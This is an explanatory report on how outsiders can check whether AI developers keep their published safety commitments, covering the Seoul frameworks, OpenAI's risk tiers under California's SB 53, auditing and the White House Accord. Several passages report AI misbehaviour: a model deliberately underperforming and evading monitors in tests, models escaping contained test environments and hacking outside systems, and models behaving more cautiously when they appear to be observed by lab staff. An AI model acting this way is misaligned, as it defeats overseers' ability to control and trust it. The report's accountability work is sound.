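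Two of those four, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, promising to publish a framework by early 2025. If the Future of Life Institute is right that neither had done so by June 2026, both were more than a year late on a clear promise. This may be the firmest evidence of a broken commitment in the index, but the companies' overall grades, an F and a D-, make it easy to miss. The Midas Project (2025) checked follow-through more directly in its February 2025 scorecard of the 16 original Seoul signatories.

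Mistral complained to Axios that the index penalizes companies that let anyone download their models. It argued that its customers can add whatever safety controls they need, and that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. This is a fair objection to some of the indicators, such as whether a company prevents customers from training its safeguards away, which is very hard once they have the weights. But a company with open models can publish a safety framework as easily as any other.

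Axios pointed out that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risks and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The institute's website quotes one of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, as saying that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes further than the evidence on Anthropic, which still promises to delay in some situations. A reviewer's general alarm probably affects the grade for existential safety more than it affects the finding that a particular pledge has changed, which anyone can check by reading the two versions.

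Checking the grades themselves is harder. Reviewers could weigh the indicators within a category however they liked. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C came from broad agreement or from an A and an F. Wang and colleagues' scores are cruder, but anyone who disagrees with one can change it and recalculate the total.

On the other hand, the index's wider range of evidence helps it catch conduct that a company would never publish. Meta's written whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but reviewers marked the company down because it had enforced an agreement that stopped someone from criticizing it. Like Wang and colleagues, the institute still has to assume that companies' official reports are true. It doesn't grade how well companies protect model weights, because they rarely publish enough about it. Outside audits could fill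 some of these gaps.

The survey could too, if more companies answered it. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that participation by more than half the companies "shows that they care". Participation has grown since the first edition, but five companies also answered the previous survey, which covered only eight. xAI has since stopped answering.

Other scorecards are less independent of the index than they may look. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' safety frameworks and updated its ratings in July 2026, gave the institute the indicators for that category and the evidence behind them. The institute's reviewers did their own grading, so agreement between the two is still informative, but any gap in the evidence could affect both. The institute also used AI Lab Watch's record of safety research and added more recent work.

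### Recording more than a point

Someone building a new scorecard can avoid many of these problems by recording one of four results for each promise, with the evidence beside it:

| Result | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Evidence shows that the company did what it promised | Anthropic described the limitations of Claude 3.5 |
| Broken | Evidence shows that it didn't, or a document it promised to publish doesn't exist | Mistral had no safety framework more than a year after the deadline |
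| No public evidence | The company could have kept the promise without outsiders knowing | Adobe's protection of its model weights |
| Doesn't apply | The promise doesn't cover the company's products | Anthropic and marks on AI-generated images, in 2024 |

In these terms, Anthropic's 80% in the White House study becomes 20 promises kept, six with no public evidence and four that didn't apply. This is harder to fit in a headline than a percentage, but readers won't mistake a lack of public evidence for a broken promise. Anthropic also gets no credit for watermarks it never had to make. If readers want a single score as well, the scorecard can include one with its weights stated, so that anyone who cares more about security than reporting can recalculate it.

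## Checking one promise against a deadline or a model release

The simplest way to check on a developer is to pick one promise to publish something, wait for the date or event that triggers it, and look for the document. The check takes an afternoon at most, and the company can't blame the result on a scoring system. Checkers often go wrong at the start by relying on someone else's summary of the promise.

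### The Seoul deadline

Each company that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. This promise is easy to check because it had a deadline and called for a public document. The table groups the 16 original signatories by what METR had found by December 2025.

| Status in December 2025 | Original signatories |
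|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something else | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Ten months after the deadline, ten of the 16 original signatories had a framework. METR's index contained 12, but two were from Magic and Nvidia, which weren't original signatories, so dividing 12 by 16 would overstate compliance. METR also found no framework from 01.AI or Minimax, which signed later. The British government added signatories to its page as late as three days before the summit, so a checker should find out when 01.AI and Minimax joined before saying they missed the deadline.

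IBM had summarized how it already governed AI but had not published a framework for severe risks. Samsung had published a safety framework for on-device AI, which runs on a phone or similar device. Either company could argue that it had nothing to report, because every reference to AI models in AGORA's copy of the Seoul text means frontier models. A model that fits on a phone is unlikely to be one.

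But the signatories promised to publish a framework, with no exception for companies without a frontier model. METR has drafted a sample framework for "pre-frontier" AI, so a company without a frontier model can still write one. It seems fair to record that IBM missed the deadline. Before recording a result for Samsung, a checker should read the on-device framework to see whether it sets thresholds for severe risks, as the Seoul text requires.

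A list of existing frameworks is less useful for finding out who was on time. By December 2025, a list would show a framework published that August the same way as one published in January. Anthropic and OpenAI clearly met the deadline, since they had published their frameworks in 2023. Meta's and Microsoft's date from February 2025, the month of the summit, so a checker would need the exact day, which an archived copy can often show.

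xAI is a clearer case of a late document. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article in The Midas Project's newsletter, reports that xAI published a draft in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders. A more complete version followed in August, six months after the deadline. An inventory should include both dates, because simply marking the promise as kept would hide the delay.

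Mistral and Zhipu still had no framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute didn't grade Inflection, Technology Innovation Institute, 01.AI or Minimax, so anyone who wants to criticize those four would need to search their websites first. Some of the companies that met the promise have kept revising their frameworks. Microsoft issued a new version in February 2026 that sets capability thresholds for dangers including loss of control.

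### What OpenAI promised about risk tiers

A promise about model releases is harder to check, because the company decides when to release a model and what to call it. For example, a public accusation against OpenAI depends on a few words in its Frontier Governance Framework.

The framework, which OpenAI published on 28 May 2026, covers four kinds of risk. They are cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, harmful manipulation such as interference in elections, and loss of control. OpenAI defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. For three of the four risks, it describes tiers of increasing capability:

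| Tier | Cyberattacks | CBRN weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives help available from public sources, or technical help with known methods | Gives little advantage over a search engine, or minor help to experts | Completes complex tasks at below expert level; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests |
| 2 | Removes bottlenecks for small groups, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Roughly matches a human expert on long tasks; reliably evades many kinds of detection |
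| 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects; monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that it is evading control |

In September, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that The Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, then GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, without publishing risk tiers.

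According to the article, OpenAI had said it would assign each new model a tier from one to three in all four categories, and had committed to different safeguards for each tier. OpenAI's own wording is looser:

| Promise as reported | Wording in the framework |
|---|---|
| Assign a tier to each new model | "We estimate systemic risks where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers" |
| Do so in all four categories | Describes tiers for three categories, but none for harmful manipulation |
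| Take set measures for each tier | Tailors safeguards to the model's capability and use, "as appropriate" |
| Publish the tiers (implied) | Publishes "details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting" |

The phrase "where appropriate and practicable" allows OpenAI to leave out a tier. That would be an awkward defence for its strongest model, though, because the company would have to explain why tiers it had just defined were impractical to use.

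The publication promise is also vague. OpenAI says it documents the results of its assessments in a Model Report, and documents its reasons for accepting a model's remaining risks. But it promises to publish only "details" in system cards or elsewhere, without specifying which ones. A critic can reasonably argue that the result of an assessment is its most important detail, while OpenAI can reply that it published pages of test results and never promised to publish the tier. The text therefore doesn't clearly require OpenAI to publish tiers, or even to assign them every time.

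### What the system cards contain

The system cards instead use ratings from OpenAI's older, voluntary Preparedness Framework. For the preview of GPT-5.6, OpenAI rated all three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk. None reached High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, gives the same ratings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the highest rating and the first time an OpenAI model has received it.

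Forlini goes too far in reporting that no section of these cards corresponds to any of the four categories. The launch version of OpenAI's Astra card has about 50 pages on alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) and on how well people can monitor the model. Both subjects bear directly on loss of control.

A reader can work out the missing tier for cyberattacks because OpenAI's explanation of Critical is very close to its description of tier 3. OpenAI says Critical means that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

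Loss of control is much harder to check. In tests where OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without detection, and it could sometimes evade monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. One of OpenAI's examples for tier 1 is a model that may subtly underperform when instructed, while a tier 2 model can *reliably* evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. Astra could plausibly belong in either tier, and only OpenAI can say which one it chose, if it chose one.

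OpenAI has had several opportunities to add tiers since the accusation. It updated the Astra card on 22 and 29 September, and the change log lists corrected health scores, newer alignment results and appendices on other products, but no tiers. A month later, OpenAI published the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on a model for the life sciences. The addendum groups its safety evaluations under the three Preparedness headings: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

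OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, uses the same three capability headings. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a detailed review of the card, quotes its ratings. Both models are rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical risk, and GPT-6.2 Astra is also rated High for AI self-improvement. None of these ratings is a tier, and none of the review's headings mentions tiers or loss of control. A tier could still appear in a table or footnote, so a critic should search the full card before adding GPT-6.2 to the accusation.

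### How good OpenAI's reply is

OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. It said its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, while the newer framework explains how its practices align with regulations. OpenAI had already given this explanation, in almost the same words, when it announced the newer framework in May.

The reply still doesn't answer the accusation. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI names that document as its framework under the California law. Following the *Preparedness Framework* is therefore relevant only where the two require the same thing, and they differ on how much harm counts as severe. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. The *Frontier Governance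 Framework*, which is newer, includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in a single incident. A model that might materially contribute to an attack that killed 200 people and did $5 billion of damage could therefore pose an unacceptable risk under the newer framework but not under the older one.

The Midas Project also objects that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control. It is right that none of the three ratings in the cards is for loss of control, but parts of the older framework do relate to it. OpenAI writes that the framework requires safeguards for Astra even when only OpenAI's staff use it, because of the model's cyber capabilities and ability to act autonomously. These safeguards include monitoring that alerts people who can stop the model's work. OpenAI also lists AI self-improvement as one of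 the ways that people could lose control of a model, so the two risks overlap.

However, safeguards and a partly overlapping rating don't amount to an assessment of the whole risk. This gap matters because OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a contained testing environment and exploited security weaknesses to reach the internet. In the newer framework, the company says it "currently" estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. The Astra card includes many test results that would inform such an estimate, but readers also need the estimate itself.

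The accusation is therefore strongest on loss of control and weakest on harmful manipulation, for which OpenAI never described any tiers. A careful reviewer would record that there is no public evidence that OpenAI assigned tiers to these models, rather than that it broke a promise to publish the tiers. OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by adding one line to each card listing the model's tiers, or by explaining why it considered tiers inappropriate or impractical.

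### Checking the next release

The same procedure works for any promise that a model release triggers:

1. Before the release, save the promise and any definitions or exceptions elsewhere in the document.
2. Write down what triggers the promise, what document should appear and what it should contain.
3. On the day of the release, save the system card and look for addenda, appendices and separate reports.
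4. Search for the company's own term, such as "tier", and then for other names for the same thing.
5. If nothing turns up, ask the company a question that it can answer in a sentence, such as "Which loss-of-control tier did you assign to GPT-6.2 Astra, and where did you publish it?"
6. Record the answer and the date, then look at the card's change log again a month later.

Saving the promise first is important because a company may reinterpret it on the day of the release. In February 2026 The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required for a model with High cyber capability. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and used the model's safety report to clarify it. OpenAI said the extra safeguards were necessary only if the model could also operate independently over long periods,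 which it believed the model couldn't do. Gallagher points out that OpenAI had also said it had no robust way to evaluate that ability. Even if OpenAI had always intended this reading, a checker should record the clarification as a change that came with the release, not as part of the original promise.

A company can also avoid a promise by defining "new model" narrowly. On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer reasoning. Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of visual reasoning, compared with 31.1% for the standard Gemini 3 Pro. When The Midas Project asked for new risk evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think had already been running on that model.

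That suspicion is plausible, but the promise applied whatever the underlying model. In its safety framework, Google had committed to new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". A checker should therefore compare the update with the previous version of Deep Think. The standard model is a poor baseline because it spends less time on each problem, so the gap between 31.1% and 84.6% probably exaggerates what the update changed.

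xAI took a narrow view of a different kind. In its August 2025 framework, it set a clear limit that it wouldn't deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI's explanation was that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. If the framework contained no such exception when the model came out, xAI crossed its own bright line, and anyone with the framework and the score could see it.

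Critics can mistakenly count one model twice. The GPT-5.6 preview and full release involved the same three models with the same ratings. OpenAI limited the preview to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request. The Midas Project's three alleged violations seem to include both releases. Whether that is fair depends on whether a limited preview counts as a launch, so a checker should report the number of models and releases separately.

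The information may also be published under an unexpected name. Someone looking for a GPT-6 Sol system card might conclude that OpenAI hadn't published one, when the information was in an appendix that the company added to the GPT-6 Astra card on 22 September. GPT-6.1 Terra has its own document, but OpenAI titled it *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). If a company promised a system card for every model, an addendum with the same content should normally count, but a checker should still confirm that it covers the new model's own test results.

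Finally, a company may do an assessment without publishing it. When The Midas Project pressed Google about Deep Think, a spokesperson said that the company had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these had confirmed the model was safe to launch. If Google promised only to do the evaluations, it may have kept its promise, but outsiders couldn't check. They could usefully ask when Google finished the evaluations and which risks they covered. They would still have to take Google's word for the answer, but it would be specific enough for an employee or auditor to contradict.

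## Checking promises about work done inside the company

Google's unpublished evaluations of Deep Think are one example of work that outsiders cannot see. A developer can also restrict access to its model weights, watch for misuse by its own staff, warn a government about a dangerous flaw or protect an employee who complains without leaving a public trace, so its website may look the same whether or not it does these things.

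### Why some evidence stays private

On its July 2026 page, Anthropic describes "two-party controls" on its models, which normally means nobody can get access without a second person's approval. To prove the controls work, Anthropic would have to publish its access logs and details of the systems behind them. A thief could use these to work out which employees to bribe or impersonate.

Other promises have the same problem. If a company published exactly which requests set off its alarms, people trying to misuse its models could stay just below the limits. Publishing a warning to a government may reveal a flaw that nobody has fixed yet. In October 2026 the White House's AI task force told developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The public can't tell whether a company has reported one in confidence. Publishing the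 details of a safety complaint from a team of five may identify the person who made it, even if the company leaves out the name.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not sharing everything relevant to the company's safety work. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training. The second reason deserves more suspicion, because the secrecy protects the company rather than the public, and a company could describe almost any embarrassing fact as commercially sensitive. Even where the first reason applies, a company can share some facts without helping an attacker much, such as which firm last tested its security and when.

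### Four substitutes for public evidence

Outsiders who can't see the work have to rely on someone who can. The table lists the main options from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What the checker sees | Who chooses and pays the checker | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own statement | There is no outside checker | Nobody | The statement |
| A certificate, such as ISO/IEC 42001 | Policies, procedures and some records, within an agreed scope | The company | The certificate and its scope, but rarely the detailed findings |
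| An outside review of a company's report | The report, perhaps including passages the public can't read | Usually the company chooses; payment varies | The reviewer's opinion, sometimes with cuts |
| An audit with access to staff and records | Interviews, logs, internal messages and test results | Usually the company | Whatever the agreement lets the auditor publish |

A company's own statement is weak evidence, though an employee could at least contradict a specific claim, such as the one about two-party controls.

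Before issuing an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a certifier checks that the company has procedures for tasks such as assessing risks, assigning responsibility and correcting faults, and that it follows them. Such certificates normally last three years, with a smaller check each year. Anthropic presents its certificate as part of an effort to get "independent validation of our risk frameworks". That description is generous because the standard doesn't limit how dangerous a model may be or specify which safeguards a dangerous one needs. A company could earn the certificate with a bad policy that it manages well. Anyone using the certificate as evidence would need to check which products and offices it covers and when it expires.

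An outside review of a risk report comes closer to checking whether the company's conclusions are right, which is what most readers care about. METR has done several for Anthropic. In October 2025 it reviewed a pilot report on the risk that one model, Claude Opus 4, would commit sabotage by secretly acting against its users' interests. METR read the unredacted version and agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It also praised the company for giving it more access than reviewers usually get and for being more open about its redactions.

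That is much better evidence than Anthropic's opinion alone, since METR could see material the public couldn't. But the review covered one kind of risk in one model, and Anthropic wrote the document under review. Such a reviewer can find a flaw in an argument but may not learn about an incident the company left out. METR's agreement about sabotage also doesn't show whether Anthropic kept its promises about, say, customers' data.

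An auditor with access to a company's records can look for violations the company hasn't disclosed. Suppose a company promises that two people will approve every use of its model weights, but staff skip the second approval 1% of the time. An auditor who picks *n* entries at random from the access log has a 1 − 0.99ⁿ chance of finding at least one violation, which is 63% for 100 entries and 95% for 300. This works only if the log is complete and the auditor, rather than the company, picks the entries.

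Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors mainly need access to people, who can explain which documents matter. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that handing an auditor a million documents has the same effect as handing over none. He also argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because only someone with the same expertise can properly check the work. Few organizations could assemble such a team.

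In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams and the right to publish what they find. A month later, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

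### The text of the Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence applies all of this to six companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026, and nearly everything in it concerns work that outsiders can't see. The text takes up a single page, with the signatures on another. It also has a second title, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which is worth knowing when searching for it. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out most of the text, including its four layers of controls and audits:

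1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they don't hack or access technical systems in "unintended ways".
2. **An internal team.** Its members check that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** This organization, which has to be independent, makes its own assessment of whether the controls work as intended.
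4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

The clause about hacking was clearly a response to earlier incidents. Mascellino notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which their models reached beyond test environments.

A critic can fairly treat the four layers as promises. The signatories wrote that companies "should" establish them, but also that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not a law requires it. No one has announced a mechanism for enforcing these promises, and President Trump called the agreement "morally binding".

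A bigger weakness is the phrase "as intended", because each company decides what it intends. Suppose a company designs a monitor to check one in every thousand actions its models take. An auditor could confirm that the monitor does this, and the company would pass, even if one in a thousand is far too few to catch a model breaking into other computers. METR's review of the sabotage report assessed how much risk remained, which is more useful to know. The Accord doesn't clearly require anyone outside the company to assess the remaining risk.

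### What outsiders can check on each date

The White House published the deadlines of 3 December 2026 in a statement on X. Stan lists five commitments, shown here with what an outsider could find out about each.

| Deadline | Commitment | What an outsider could check | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company names the team and its head | Whether the team can delay a release |
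| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name and its other business with the company | How much the auditor can see |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Whether the roadmap is public and contains dates | Whether the work is on schedule |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Whether the company publishes the standards or confirms that they exist | Whether staff follow them |
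| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent board committee to meet and review compliance | Whether the committee met and who its members are | What it read and decided |

Only the roadmap commitment includes a promise to announce anything. A company could keep the other four without saying so publicly, so if it has named no auditor by 1 January, the scorecard entry should be "no public evidence" rather than "broken". The next step is to ask the company, "Who is your external auditor under the Accord, and when did the contract start?" A company that has hired an auditor has little reason not to answer, and a refusal would be worth reporting.

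The first commitment may be the easiest to meet without changing anything, because these companies already employ people to work on safety and could give an existing group a new name. A reporter should ask how many people joined the team, whom its head reports to and what it does that nobody did before.

The commitment set a deadline for hiring an auditor but no date for the audit to begin or end. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, have the auditor start the following summer, receive the findings in 2028, publish none of them, and still meet that deadline.

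The order of the deadlines also limits what the first board reviews can achieve. An auditor hired on the last day of December would have only 31 days to examine a frontier developer before the board committee is due to meet. The minimum standards aren't due until the day of the meeting, so the auditor might spend that month without a final standard to test the controls against. A committee that meets on time may have little to review except the company's own account. Its second meeting should be more informative, but it has no date.

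The wording of the December statement matters as much as the dates. In the passages quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to form the team and hire the auditor, but said only that they "will aim" to have the board committee meet. A company whose committee met in February would have missed its aim without clearly breaking a promise. Faisal's (2026) *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* reports that the committee "must meet" by the deadline, but applies "will aim" to the commitments in general. Anyone relying on that article would judge companies too strictly on the board review and too leniently on the auditor.

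The September and December texts differ in two more ways. The September Accord calls for an "independent" auditor or evaluator, while the quoted December passage refers only to "an external auditor". The Accord also covers models accessing systems in "unintended" ways, while the December text says "unexpected". If a company knows that its model tends to break out of test environments, another escape would be unintended but hardly unexpected. Nothing suggests that the December statement replaced the Accord, so companies should still have to meet the stricter wording of each. Checkers should copy both from the originals, since news reports can misquote them. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, for example, misquotes the Accord as forbidding models to hack in "intended ways".

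Elon Musk signed for xAI in September, but the December statement names SpaceX, another of his companies. Before checking the last commitment, an outsider needs to know which company's board is responsible for the review. Faisal also reports that the task force and the companies will now communicate through the Frontier Model Forum. Neither Nvidia nor xAI was a member in mid-2025, so outsiders should find out whether they have joined or have some other arrangement.

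### Who counts as an independent auditor

The Accord doesn't define independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls it is checking, or agree on a scope too narrow to cover the biggest risks. Customers could then mistake a favourable report on a small part of the company for an endorsement of the whole.

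Desai's proposals are sensible, although she runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules about who may perform them. Auditors would disclose their commercial relationships with the company before starting, work from defined criteria, explain their methods and have someone else review the quality of their work. Their reports would state what they examined, what they excluded and any important findings. She also wants minimum qualifications for auditors, but warns against making audits too expensive for smaller developers.

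She gives one example of how existing methods might combine. The AICPA, an accountants' association, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents, have announced a joint service. It pairs SOC 2 examinations, in which accountants assess a company's controls over data, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Regular retests suit AI well because a model that passed in January may be obsolete by June. But the service is for AI agents, and a frontier developer also makes promises about training, security and release decisions.

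Anthropic's own conditions for evaluators are that they have expertise in testing frontier models, hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and don't depend on it financially. Financial dependence is harder to judge than equity, because a contract that means little to a firm as large as Accenture could keep a small non-profit operating. A large firm may also have other business with the developer that it doesn't want to lose. Anthropic could help readers judge this by publishing what it pays each evaluator and what else it buys from them or sells to them.

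Access can also threaten independence. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who get a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks will find it hard to criticize people who have almost become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called Amodei's plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also believes auditors can't do their job without access to people, so keeping auditors out of the building isn't a good solution. A company could instead rotate the auditors every year or so, and let the board committee rather than management choose and dismiss them. The Accord has the auditors report to that committee but doesn't specify who appoints them.

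The other main dispute is over redactions. Amodei wants Anthropic to keep the right to remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Chiodo thinks that a company that starts by reserving that right has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects redactions to be a political and commercial matter rather than a technical one.

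Chiodo goes too far, because an auditor who found a way to steal model weights shouldn't publish instructions. But "proprietary" could cover almost anything inside an AI company. A better rule would let the auditor publish the number of redactions, the reason for each and whether they think any of them changes the overall conclusion, though readers still wouldn't know what the company had removed.

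Even a fully independent auditor may not see how a model normally behaves. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, reported that frontier models behaved differently when researchers kept the tasks the same but varied the identity they presented to the model. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers when the user appeared to be an AI lab employee. An evaluator who tests a model from an employee's account might therefore see better behaviour than customers do. Chiodo suggests sampling a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples don't help people anticipate new problems.

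Government testers avoid some of these conflicts because they don't need the company's money. Anthropic works with the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The American centre, apparently now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. But according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, and this has raised concerns about its independence. The White House negotiated the Accord and has an interest in its success, so a favourable government assessment of the six companies would raise the same questions about independence as a private one.

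### Employees as a source of evidence

Employees often know about a broken promise long before an auditor does. Anthropic describes three ways for its staff to raise concerns: an emergency system for incidents involving harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. As Anthropic describes it, the anonymous channel doesn't cover the company's other promises. An employee who thought the company was breaking the Accord might have to use the general forum, unless the same conduct also violated the policy.

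Outsiders can confirm that such channels exist, but not that they work. In its description, Anthropic doesn't say how many reports it receives or what happens to them. Yearly totals would help, as long as they were large enough not to identify anyone. A total of zero would be hard to interpret, since it could mean nothing went wrong or nobody trusted the channel. How a company treats people who speak up is better evidence than its written policy, which is why the Future of Life Institute's reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement against a critic.

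California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Frontier developers may not punish them for reporting certain problems to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

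This protection has large gaps for someone checking voluntary commitments. It doesn't cover most of a company's employees, although other whistleblower laws may help them. It also doesn't protect reports made to journalists. Breaking a voluntary promise isn't in itself a violation of SB 53. An employee who learned that a company had never hired the auditor it promised under the Accord would be much better protected if the company had made the same promise in its compliance framework, which the law requires it to follow. Companies that want staff to report broken promises could close this gap by promising not to retaliate against anyone who reports a breach of any commitment on their page.

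Evidence from inside a company sometimes becomes public. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a *New York Times* report, published the day the companies signed the Accord, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. According to Duball, the newspaper had seen company emails in which executives called for faster model testing, and the tests then went ahead without adequate security checks.

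An auditor with full access could find emails like those, which a company would be unlikely to put in a system card. Leaked emails still need careful handling, because the leaker chooses which ones to pass on, and executives who ignore a warning haven't necessarily broken a promise. To show that they had, a checker would have to find the commitment on security or testing that was in force when they received the warning, and compare its exact words with what the executives did next.

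## When a published promise can be enforced

Someone who matches leaked emails to the right commitment may be able to prove that a company broke its word. Whether anyone can make the company pay for it depends mostly on which document contained the promise and who relied on it. A commitment is binding if a court, a regulator or the other party to a contract can enforce it. These are the main ways that could happen in the United States:

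| Route | Who can act | What they have to show | What the company risks | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | The company didn't follow its compliance framework, missed a required document or report, or made a materially false statement about catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million per violation | No public case |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | The attorney general and some other public lawyers; customers who lost money | An unlawful, unfair or misleading business practice | Court orders and repayment, plus penalties in cases brought by the state | The attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 |
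| Federal consumer law | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | An unfair or deceptive practice that affects consumers | Usually an order first, then penalties for breaking it | The FTC demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI in October 2026 |
| An agreement with a state | The state | The company broke one of the terms | Depends on the agreement | No public case |
| Securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and investors | A false statement that mattered to investors, usually one the company knew was false or was reckless about | Fines or damages | None known about a frontier safety commitment |

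### What SB 53 makes binding

Most of the duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) fall on large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using its own models internally.

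The law leaves developers to set the thresholds and choose the tests. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, told Forlini that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are", as long as they follow through.

The law also covers only catastrophic risks. These are foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The law therefore doesn't cover most of the subjects on a page like Anthropic's, such as elections, privacy and electricity prices.

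To win a penalty against a company for violating its framework, the attorney general has to show what the framework required and that the company didn't do it, but not that anyone was hurt or misled. Only the attorney general can bring such a case, so a customer or watchdog who finds a violation can do little more than report it. Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents can themselves sue over retaliation. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee even without the report.

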